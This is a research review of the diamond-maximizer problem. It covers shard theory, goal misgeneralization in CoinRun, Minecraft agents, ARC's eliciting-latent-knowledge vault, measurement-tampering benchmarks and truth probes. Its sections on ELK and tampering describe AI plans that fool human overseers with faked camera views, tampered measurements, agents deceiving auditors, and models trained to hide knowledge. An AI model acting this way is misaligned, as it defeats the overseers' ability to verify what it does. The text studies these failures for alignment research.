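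Soares next argued that the agent would come to value things that merely accompany diamonds in training, such as glitter, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to a diamond rather than the diamond's existence. Turner asked why these would replace the interest in diamonds rather than coexist with it. He agreed that this was one of the main ways the story could fail, but thought fairly simple measures would probably deal with it. The decoys are one such measure, and they help against glitter. They don't help with closeness, because the agent is rewarded for going near diamonds. "Be near a diamond" fits every scene in the table, and none of them rewards the agent for a diamond that exists somewhere else. Turner expected the finished agent to have separate desires to acquire diamonds, make them, see them and be near them.

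Soares's last objection to the training was that these desires might combine into something other than a love of diamonds once the agent reflected on them. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one at a time but could drop a nuclear bomb that killed as many. On reflection, they might decide to care more about distant strangers, or less about the people in front of them. People also don't always side with their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only slightly uneasy about it, and still side with the unease.

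Turner replied that an agent that chooses mainly by what leads to more diamonds wouldn't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer. The pleasure of mocking rivals loses out because it directly opposes other things the person cares about. A desire for diamonds and a desire for, say, staples compete only for materials, so the agent could use one kind of comet for staples and another for diamonds. He agreed that the question needed much more serious work, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how coalitions of values behave.

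A commenter thought that the desires most closely tied to the agent's planning, such as curiosity or the pursuit of power, would have the advantage. Someone who feels an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it usually treats the urge as a fact about themselves to plan around, rather than concluding that eating ice cream is a moral good. A reflective agent might do the same with its urge to approach diamonds. Another commenter suggested rewarding the agent during training when it reflects and concludes that it wants more diamonds. But an agent that understood its training by then could produce that conclusion without meaning it.

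Turner's argument from self-protection is persuasive, but it assumes that the agent can tell which plans lead to fewer diamonds. The agent judges plans by whatever its diamond concept refers to at the time. If the concept shifted when the agent's world model changed, the agent will defend the shifted version just as carefully.

The discussion also covered evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and gave them desires for things like sex and their children's safety. One participant doubted that people would give up having children as they became more capable. Another answered that birth rates already tend to fall as education and income rise, partly because contraception separates sex from reproduction, and that a population reproducing below replacement level eventually dies out. On this view, desires that merely accompany a goal can serve it well for a long time but stop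 doing so when new options appear.

Soares's remaining complaint was that making a lot of diamond isn't the problem MIRI had posed. Turner agreed that he hadn't solved MIRI's problem. He compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though nobody can predict what the finished network will look like inside.

### Coins at the end of the level

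The best-known experiment on the second objection uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, beside a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the hazards skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

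Agents often collect the coin by accident because it lies in their path, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the randomized levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was highest near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, but the actor went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far. The reward was for reaching the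 coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, so each part suggests a different goal for the agent.

In another of their tests, agents learned to use keys to open chests in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. Only opening a chest earned a reward. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for. Soares predicted this kind of side effect, where a useful step toward a reward becomes a goal.

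Turner himself cited videos of these experiments as weak to moderate evidence for shard theory. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agents to find coins anywhere. Like Turner's decoys, these fixes require only small changes to training. A similar fix was less effective in a maze where agents had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. They kept using position as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

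To choose such examples, designers must guess which substitute goal the agent might learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes.

A 2025 paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tries to make rare, informative examples count for more. Standard training maximizes the average reward. If only one level in 10,000 distinguishes a diamond from a sapphire, an agent that always gets that level wrong loses 0.01% of its average reward, which may be too little for training to correct. Minimax regret training looks at how far the agent falls short of the best possible reward on each level, called its "regret", and minimizes the largest such shortfall. The mistake about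 the sapphire then counts in full, however rare the level is. The paper proves that the wrong goal can survive approximate training on average reward but not approximate training on minimax regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the minimax regret policy. This approach still requires training levels in which the two goals differ, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

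Unlike the robot in Turner's story, which would already have a concept of diamonds, the CoinRun agents began as random networks, so they had no concept of a coin before the rewards started. They also had no memory and saw only the current frame, so they couldn't have wanted a coin that was out of sight. The experiments show, as Turner accepted, that rewarding the right thing doesn't guarantee the right goal, but they didn't test how much a pretrained concept would help.

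### Whether early goals last

Turner's plan also requires the agent's early interest in diamonds to last through later learning. A commenter on his proposal identified this as its main assumption and doubted that it holds for very large networks. Each update changes a large network only slightly, so the order in which it learns things might matter less. Such a network might also strengthen every concept that predicts reward, not just the one it learned first. The commenter thought it too good to be true that the quirks separating ordinary training from ideal learning would be exactly what alignment requires. Turner replied that this wasn't a reason for the plan to fail, and that people may have the same helpful properties because of how they learn.

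Brown and Young tested how long early goals last in small networks. Their agents learned to find a coloured shape in a maze, and some then learned to find a different one. The researchers ran each agent through 100 two-object mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond shape and then on a cross, still strongly preferred blue things and diamond shapes. In general, features that appeared only in a two-stage agent's first goal kept much of their value after the second stage.

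A feature shared by both goals became stronger and held back the learning of the other feature in the second goal. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model explains why. Suppose that an object's value to the agent is the sum of the weights of its features, and that training continues until the goal object reaches a value of v*. If all features are equally easy to learn, the weights change by

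w_new = w_old + ((v* − φ·w_old) / ‖φ‖²) · φ

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. A coloured shape has two features, so each takes half of whatever value is missing. With v* set to 8, training on a red plus sign and then on a red cross gives these weights:

| Feature | After the red plus | After the red plus, then the red cross | After the red cross alone |
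|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Plus | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 2 | 4 |

When the second stage begins, red already supplies half of the required value, so the cross gains less. At the end, the red cross is worth 8 and the red plus is worth 10, so the agent would still prefer the plus, the object from the first stage.

This supports Turner's claim that a concept which already earns reward can hinder the learning of competing concepts. But the effect would protect a wrong goal equally well. If the robot first learned to approach glitter, that habit could interfere with learning about diamonds.

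The order of the training stages made only a modest difference overall. Brown and Young's full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for a version that ignored the order and 77.3% for one that used only the last stage. An agent's history therefore matters a good deal, but what it learned matters more than when it learned it. The networks had 4.8 million parameters and went through at most two stages, so the results don't resolve the commenter's worry about very large networks.

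A *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift in language model agents gives some evidence from larger systems. After working towards an intermediate goal for longer, models stated goals that were further from their original instructions, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a changed goal in 240 runs. But these models got their goals from written instructions, and a model can state a goal correctly without acting on it.

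### Diamonds in Minecraft

Some trained agents obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft. A player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools, find iron and dig deep underground, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the first program to learn this from scratch, without human examples. The result was first released in 2023 as *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*.

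DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts the results of its actions, including future rewards. It then practises inside the model, choosing actions that lead to high predicted reward. This is close to the design Hibbard wanted, in which an agent evaluates states of a model it has learned. But DreamerV3 learns what to value from the rewards it receives, so nobody has to identify what represents diamonds in its model.

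Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game itself during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tested it in 1,000 hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. None of the agents they compared it with obtained any. The recordings came with a log of game events, which the researchers used as rewards for 20 tasks, including "mine_diamond".

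The log ties the agent's reward to diamonds themselves, which nobody knows how to do in reality. Minecraft's program records the type of every block, much as AIXI-atomic's world model marks every carbon atom as type 6, and it logs an event when a player mines a diamond. A convincing picture of a diamond wouldn't trigger the event, and no discovery in physics could change what the event means. For a robot in the real world, someone would have to build a detector, which might mistake moissanite for diamond. Hafner and colleagues cite the difficulty of providing rewards in real time as one reason for not training physical robots by trial and error.

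Dreamer 4 still practises on rewards estimated by a learned predictor, so it could in principle learn to reach imagined situations that the predictor wrongly rates as successes. The researchers limited this by keeping its behaviour close to what it had learned from the recordings. They could also check its results in the actual game, where only real Minecraft diamonds counted.

### Changing the world model after the rewards stop

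Neither Dreamer agent had to preserve its goal across a change in its world model without new rewards. DreamerV3's world model changes while the agent learns to act, but its reward predictor keeps learning from the game's rewards. If the model starts to represent diamonds differently, the predictor learns from new rewards which of the new states are valuable. Dreamer 4's designers avoided the issue by freezing the main network, including its world model, while the agent practised.

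The other experiments leave the same gap. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin after training, so their agents' networks did not change in the new surroundings. Brown and Young kept training their agents, but with rewards for a new object, and they measured preferences between objects without checking how the networks represented the objects.

In Turner's story, the agent eventually controls its own training and keeps revising its world model without a designer to correct it. A closer test would stop the rewards once an agent reliably sought diamonds, then train only its world model, using data that forced it to represent diamonds in a new way. Minecraft would suit this test well because researchers could keep counting the diamonds without showing the agent the count. If the agent stopped seeking diamonds, Turner could reply that it was too simple to protect its own goal. If it kept seeking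 them, researchers would have evidence that a learned goal can survive some changes of representation, though an agent that discovered it was a server farm would face a much larger change.

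## Reading off from a trained model whether the diamond is there

The designers of a Minecraft agent don't need to find what represents a diamond in its world model, because the game itself counts diamonds. Outside a game, the best record of where a diamond is may be inside the AI. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked how to train a network to report the information it holds, and called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification.

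### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The AI runs many series of actions through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest.

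Some of these plans might leave the vault empty but hide this, for example by putting a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. People watching the predicted video wouldn't notice. But the predictor must have taken the screen into account somehow, or it couldn't have predicted the picture. ARC therefore adds a second output to the network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple plans, where they can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about plans they can't follow.

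To see what the reporter might learn, ARC assumes that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. At least two reporters would then fit the training data. The direct translator works out the values of the person's variables from the predictor's. Here it would search the points in space for the diamond and report which of the person's locations it is in. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

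If z is the predictor's internal state and v(z) is the part of it that encodes the actions and the video, the two reporters are

direct translator: T(z)

human simulator: H(v(z))

where T translates between the two sets of variables and H is a person's reasoning.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
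|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The thief hides the theft behind a torn screen | Picture of a diamond with a rip in it | No | No | Yes |
| The thief hides the theft behind a perfect screen | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, which people can't label. If people mislabel any of the other cases, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistake. An AI that used the human simulator would still favour plans that fool people.

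### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC studied the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where the method would produce the human simulator. The method fails if the situation is coherent, however unlikely, because ARC wanted a method that would still work for systems much more capable than people. Borderline cases don't count, so the breaker has to describe a plain failure, in which the diamond is gone and the predictor has clearly taken that into account.

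One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, so training penalizes it. The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would catch every trick the operator can devise, but it would still miss one that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

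The builder might then give people AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results, to increase the operator's knowledge. The breaker answers that the predictor learned by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, and that gradient descent may discover things more efficiently than any process people can follow. ARC compares this to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. So with limited resources, the predictor could learn things that the assisted people don't.

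In a more speculative proposal, people adopt the predictor's kind of knowledge directly. A computer would search for the change to people's model of the world that lets them predict the videos best. This should recover whatever gradient descent could have found with the same computing power. But the best model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every frame of the video and still not know how to label what happened, which is the ontology identification problem again. ARC compares their position to receiving the code of a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. The correct match between the code and everyday objects might be obvious once someone found it, but ARC wanted a method for recognising it in any model.

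ARC didn't think it very likely that an AI would replace people's physics with something as foreign as vibrating strings. It worried more about messy mismatches, where a network's internal computations don't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept. It put this problem's share of the remaining difficulty in ELK at anywhere from 5% to 50%.

Designers could penalize some feature of the human simulator instead of improving the labels. The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, so a preference for simple reporters might exclude it. This fails if the predictor is large enough, because the model of a person stays the same size while a translation from atoms to "there is a diamond in the room" may keep growing as the predictor becomes more detailed. Designers could also penalize reporters that can't answer until the predictor has produced the final video, since the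 translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. ARC's counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft takes place.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas, and according to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes. One of the winning ideas was to require that similar situations get similar answers. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. At that point the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although hardly anything has changed in the room. To use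 this idea, designers need to measure how similar the predictor's internal representations of two situations are. The method would fail if the predictor stored its beliefs as sentences, because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can describe very different situations.

A commentary on ARC's report argued that even a reporter that does translate the predictor's variables may misinterpret them. Many interpretations could make all the training answers true, and most would have nothing to do with diamonds.

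In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC suspected that better data would never be enough. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, then every agent capable enough to do as well as possible simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may still produce a simulator. The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect an agent's internals and favour honest ones. It also assumes that the agent and its developers share the same variables, so training can produce a simulator instead of an honest agent even without a difference in ontology. Friedl and colleagues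 note that when the ontologies do differ, it is unclear what an honest answer would be about something that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

### What a general solution would imply

A February 2022 response to ARC's report considers what would follow if somebody solved the problem. It assumes an automatic method that takes a predictor and some labelled cases and produces a reporter. This reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It also answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled.

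Such a method can build on its own results. If B₀ is the set of cases where the old reporter answers "yes" and B₁ is the same for a new one, then

B = B₀ ∪ B₁

also contains no mistakes, and it is larger than B₀. The designers can add the new cases to their training data, train another predictor and run the method again. As long as they can keep finding predictors whose internal computations are useful for the question, the process has no reason to stop until it covers every case. The response doesn't prove that it would get there, since the gains might become smaller and smaller.

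The result seems too good, because how a concept should extend to unfamiliar cases can depend on what people want. The response gives the example of a surgical robot that turns somebody's dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All the dog's organs work, but it can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. If the owner asked only whether the dog would be healthy, a "yes" would be disastrous. Yet nobody would mind if the vault's diamond became its own mirror image. The training labels cover ordinary dogs and diamonds, so they can't explain this difference. The response concludes that a reliable method would have to detect when to stop extending a concept, or else extend it correctly without limit, and that either would require information about people's values that the data don't contain. It calls this an informal argument, not a proof of impossibility.

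One reader replied that the missing information comes in with the assumption that every case has a right answer. Without that assumption, a reporter could answer "ambiguous" to strange cases, and a planner could choose plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. Another objected that ARC had asked only about cases with clear answers, while the argument moves on to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. A third expected the process to stop at a smaller set, which could still contain many clear-cut thefts that people can't see. The response's defenders answered that a system needs to know people's values to tell which changes make a case strange. For example, it would need to know why people accept a dog being moved or rotated but not reflected.

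The replies seem stronger for diamonds, since a maximizer loses little by refusing doubtful cases, as with isotopes. The argument also relies heavily on the reporter never being wrong. If each round had a 1% chance of letting in a false "yes", the chance of 100 rounds without one would be about 37%, and each error would enter the next round's training data. The authors suspected that the argument would survive a much weaker guarantee, but didn't show it.

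### Recovering answers the model doesn't give

Experiments on real networks can test three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a network contains a concept, meaning that someone who already had the right answers could locate it. The second is that designers can find the concept without those answers. The third is that the concept is reliable enough to serve as a goal, even when a planner is searching for ways to satisfy it.

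Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested the first two in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the question and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. In the main test, they trained a probe on Alice's easiest questions and applied it to Bob's hardest, where the model's own answer is wrong.

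The metric for each probe was the chance that it gave a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| How the probe learned | Score on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| From the correct answers to Bob's questions | 0.86 |
| From the correct answers to Alice's easy questions (best method) | 0.79 |
| From Bob's wrong answers | 0.53 |

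The top row shows that the correct answer is almost as easy to read from the network in Bob's contexts as in Alice's, where the score is 0.87. The middle row is closer to the situation of the vault's designers, who can label only easy cases. On average, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's knowledge and Alice's. The share ranged from 40% (science questions) to 92% (the sentiment of reviews), except on the questions about capitals and authors. The models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes on those questions, so the gap was too small for the percentages to mean much.

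Alice always answers correctly, so a probe trained on her questions could learn either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, much as ARC's reporter could learn either to translate or to simulate. Probes on the network's middle layers usually learned the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) returns to this ambiguity and also cites a finding that a change of style alone can make probes on a 27-billion-parameter model perform no better than chance.

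Two of the methods Mallen and colleagues tried need almost no labels. They look for a direction in the network's activity along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. These methods rarely imitated Bob, but they recovered only 54% of the gap. When the researchers trained them on all the questions, as their inventors had intended, the share recovered fell to 15% for one method and 36% for the other. An alarm that learned what the network's activity normally looks like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual did better, distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95.

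These results are encouraging, but the researchers had taught the models the right answers, so they knew the models had this knowledge. Every question also used concepts that people already have. A network that predicted sums without a concept of addition would have been a harder test.

Later work has found that networks represent truth in a less unified way than the early results suggested. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe on each of several tasks and found that the probes generally failed on the other tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on. But when the statements included "not", probes on layers 4 to 10 called almost all the true ones false and the false ones true. Probes on the middle layers didn't have this problem.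 Testing an early-layer probe only on statements without "not" would not have revealed it.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest where such a direction could come from. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a network that can tell them apart is better at predicting what comes next. Their one-layer model first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false. If large models learn truth this way, the direction might track what is written in reliable texts, which would be of little use for detecting a diamond that no text describes.

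Ordinary models may also have less unreported knowledge than the quirky ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes that they mostly do not. But some knowledge does go unreported. For *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models registered the change, finding the text after it more surprising, yet almost none could say what had happened. Models that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

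*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes "secret-keeper" models, which are trained to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they have it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that are already censored, so researchers don't have to train them to conceal information. Other researchers are working on better reporters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona to report what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which kind it is facing, in the hope that it will answer well when told that the evaluator is ideal. This is a direct attempt to get past the human simulator, but the model still has to infer what an ideal evaluator would say from examples judged only by imperfect ones.

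### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into a computer program. The vault is a Python list that initially contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then each run a few lines of code. Three measurements check how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber can take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, or rewrite the function that prints the description.

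The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements from the code, and it did this well. They then tried to turn it into a detector of real diamonds, using 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. The diamond was missing from one in five of the untrusted examples where all three measurements indicated it was there, and the data had no labels showing which ones.

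Four methods beat the simple baselines on this task. One of them starts from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that someone tampered with only some of them. It trains a probe to recognise such cases and relies on successful tampering looking similar inside the model. That assumption is reasonable if the robber is careless, but ARC's list of counterexamples includes undetectable tampering that has nothing recognisable in common with the detectable kind.

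The methods did less well on more realistic tasks. One was to judge whether a computer program that had passed its tests was correct, and the simple baselines beat the specialised methods at it. Another used stories about an AI that has to make a profit and might fool the auditors instead. Some probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the others, so their answers tended to be wrong when there was tampering.

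The diamond in this experiment is a Python object that is either in the list or not, so the researchers could check every answer. But the experiment doesn't test what happens when a predictor divides up the world differently from its designers.

### Whether networks and people form similar concepts

The search for a concept would be easier if capable networks tended to form the same concepts as people, and the theory of natural latents is an attempt to derive this. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared model of reality. They measured how closely two networks match in which items they represent as most alike, and found that better language models matched vision models more closely. The match was still low, at about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers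 asked whether that indicated convergence or large remaining differences.

Comparisons with people give the hypothesis only partial support. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 language models on 128 familiar objects, such as lions and banjos. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more like a third. They turned the answers into a map of similarities and compared it with one based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were among the closest to people. The number of parameters made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that networks converge on human concepts just by getting bigger, though the largest model had only 42 billion parameters.

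Vision models differ from people in a consistent way. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a study by Google DeepMind and others that showed people and models three pictures and asked for the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish, but most models chose the cat because they gave more weight to features such as background colour and texture. The researchers then adjusted a model to match a set of human judgements, used it to generate millions more, and trained other models on those. The retrained models agreed with people much more often and were also better at learning a new category from a single picture. So a network's concepts don't always match people's at first, but further training can bring them closer.

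However, agreement with people about similarity may not be what a diamond maximizer needs. Asked to pick the odd one out from a diamond, a moissanite and a lump of coal, most people would presumably pick the coal, since the other two are sparkling gems. By composition, the odd one out is the moissanite, which is half silicon, while coal is mostly carbon. A network trained to match people's choices would learn to put diamond and moissanite close together.

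### From a concept to a goal

A probe that reads a concept correctly may still be useless for controlling what the network does with it. In the quirky models, two ways of fitting a probe to the same activity recovered almost the same share of the gap, 68% and 69%. But when Mallen and colleagues intervened on the directions the probes found, directions from one method influenced the model's answers far more than those from the other. The less influential directions were good indicators of the truth, but the model's answers depended mostly on something else.

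Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a related problem with features, the components into which researchers divide a network's activity. They tested several concepts at once, including the sentiment, voice and tense of a text. A feature typically responded to only one concept, though each concept was spread across many features. But steering a single feature, by raising or lowering its activity, often affected many concepts. If "diamond" behaves the same way, a designer who turned up a diamond feature might also change how much the system cares about jewellery or wealth, even if the feature had responded only to diamonds in every test.

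Designers could use the reporter to filter plans without changing the network's motives. Suppose the vault's AI has 1,000 plans whose predicted video shows a diamond, and 100 of them involve tampering. A reporter that correctly judges 95% of each kind would pass 855 plans without tampering and 5 with it. A random choice from these would avoid tampering 99.4% of the time. But an AI that looked for the easiest plan would choose one of the 5 if faking a diamond is easier than guarding one. A better reporter lets fewer bad plans through, but a more capable planner can consider more plans, and it can fake the diamond if even one bad plan passes.

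The meaning of the reading may also change. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a change that requires neither new physics nor further training. A goal tied to one direction in a network's activity might therefore refer to diamonds at the start of a conversation and to something else by the end.
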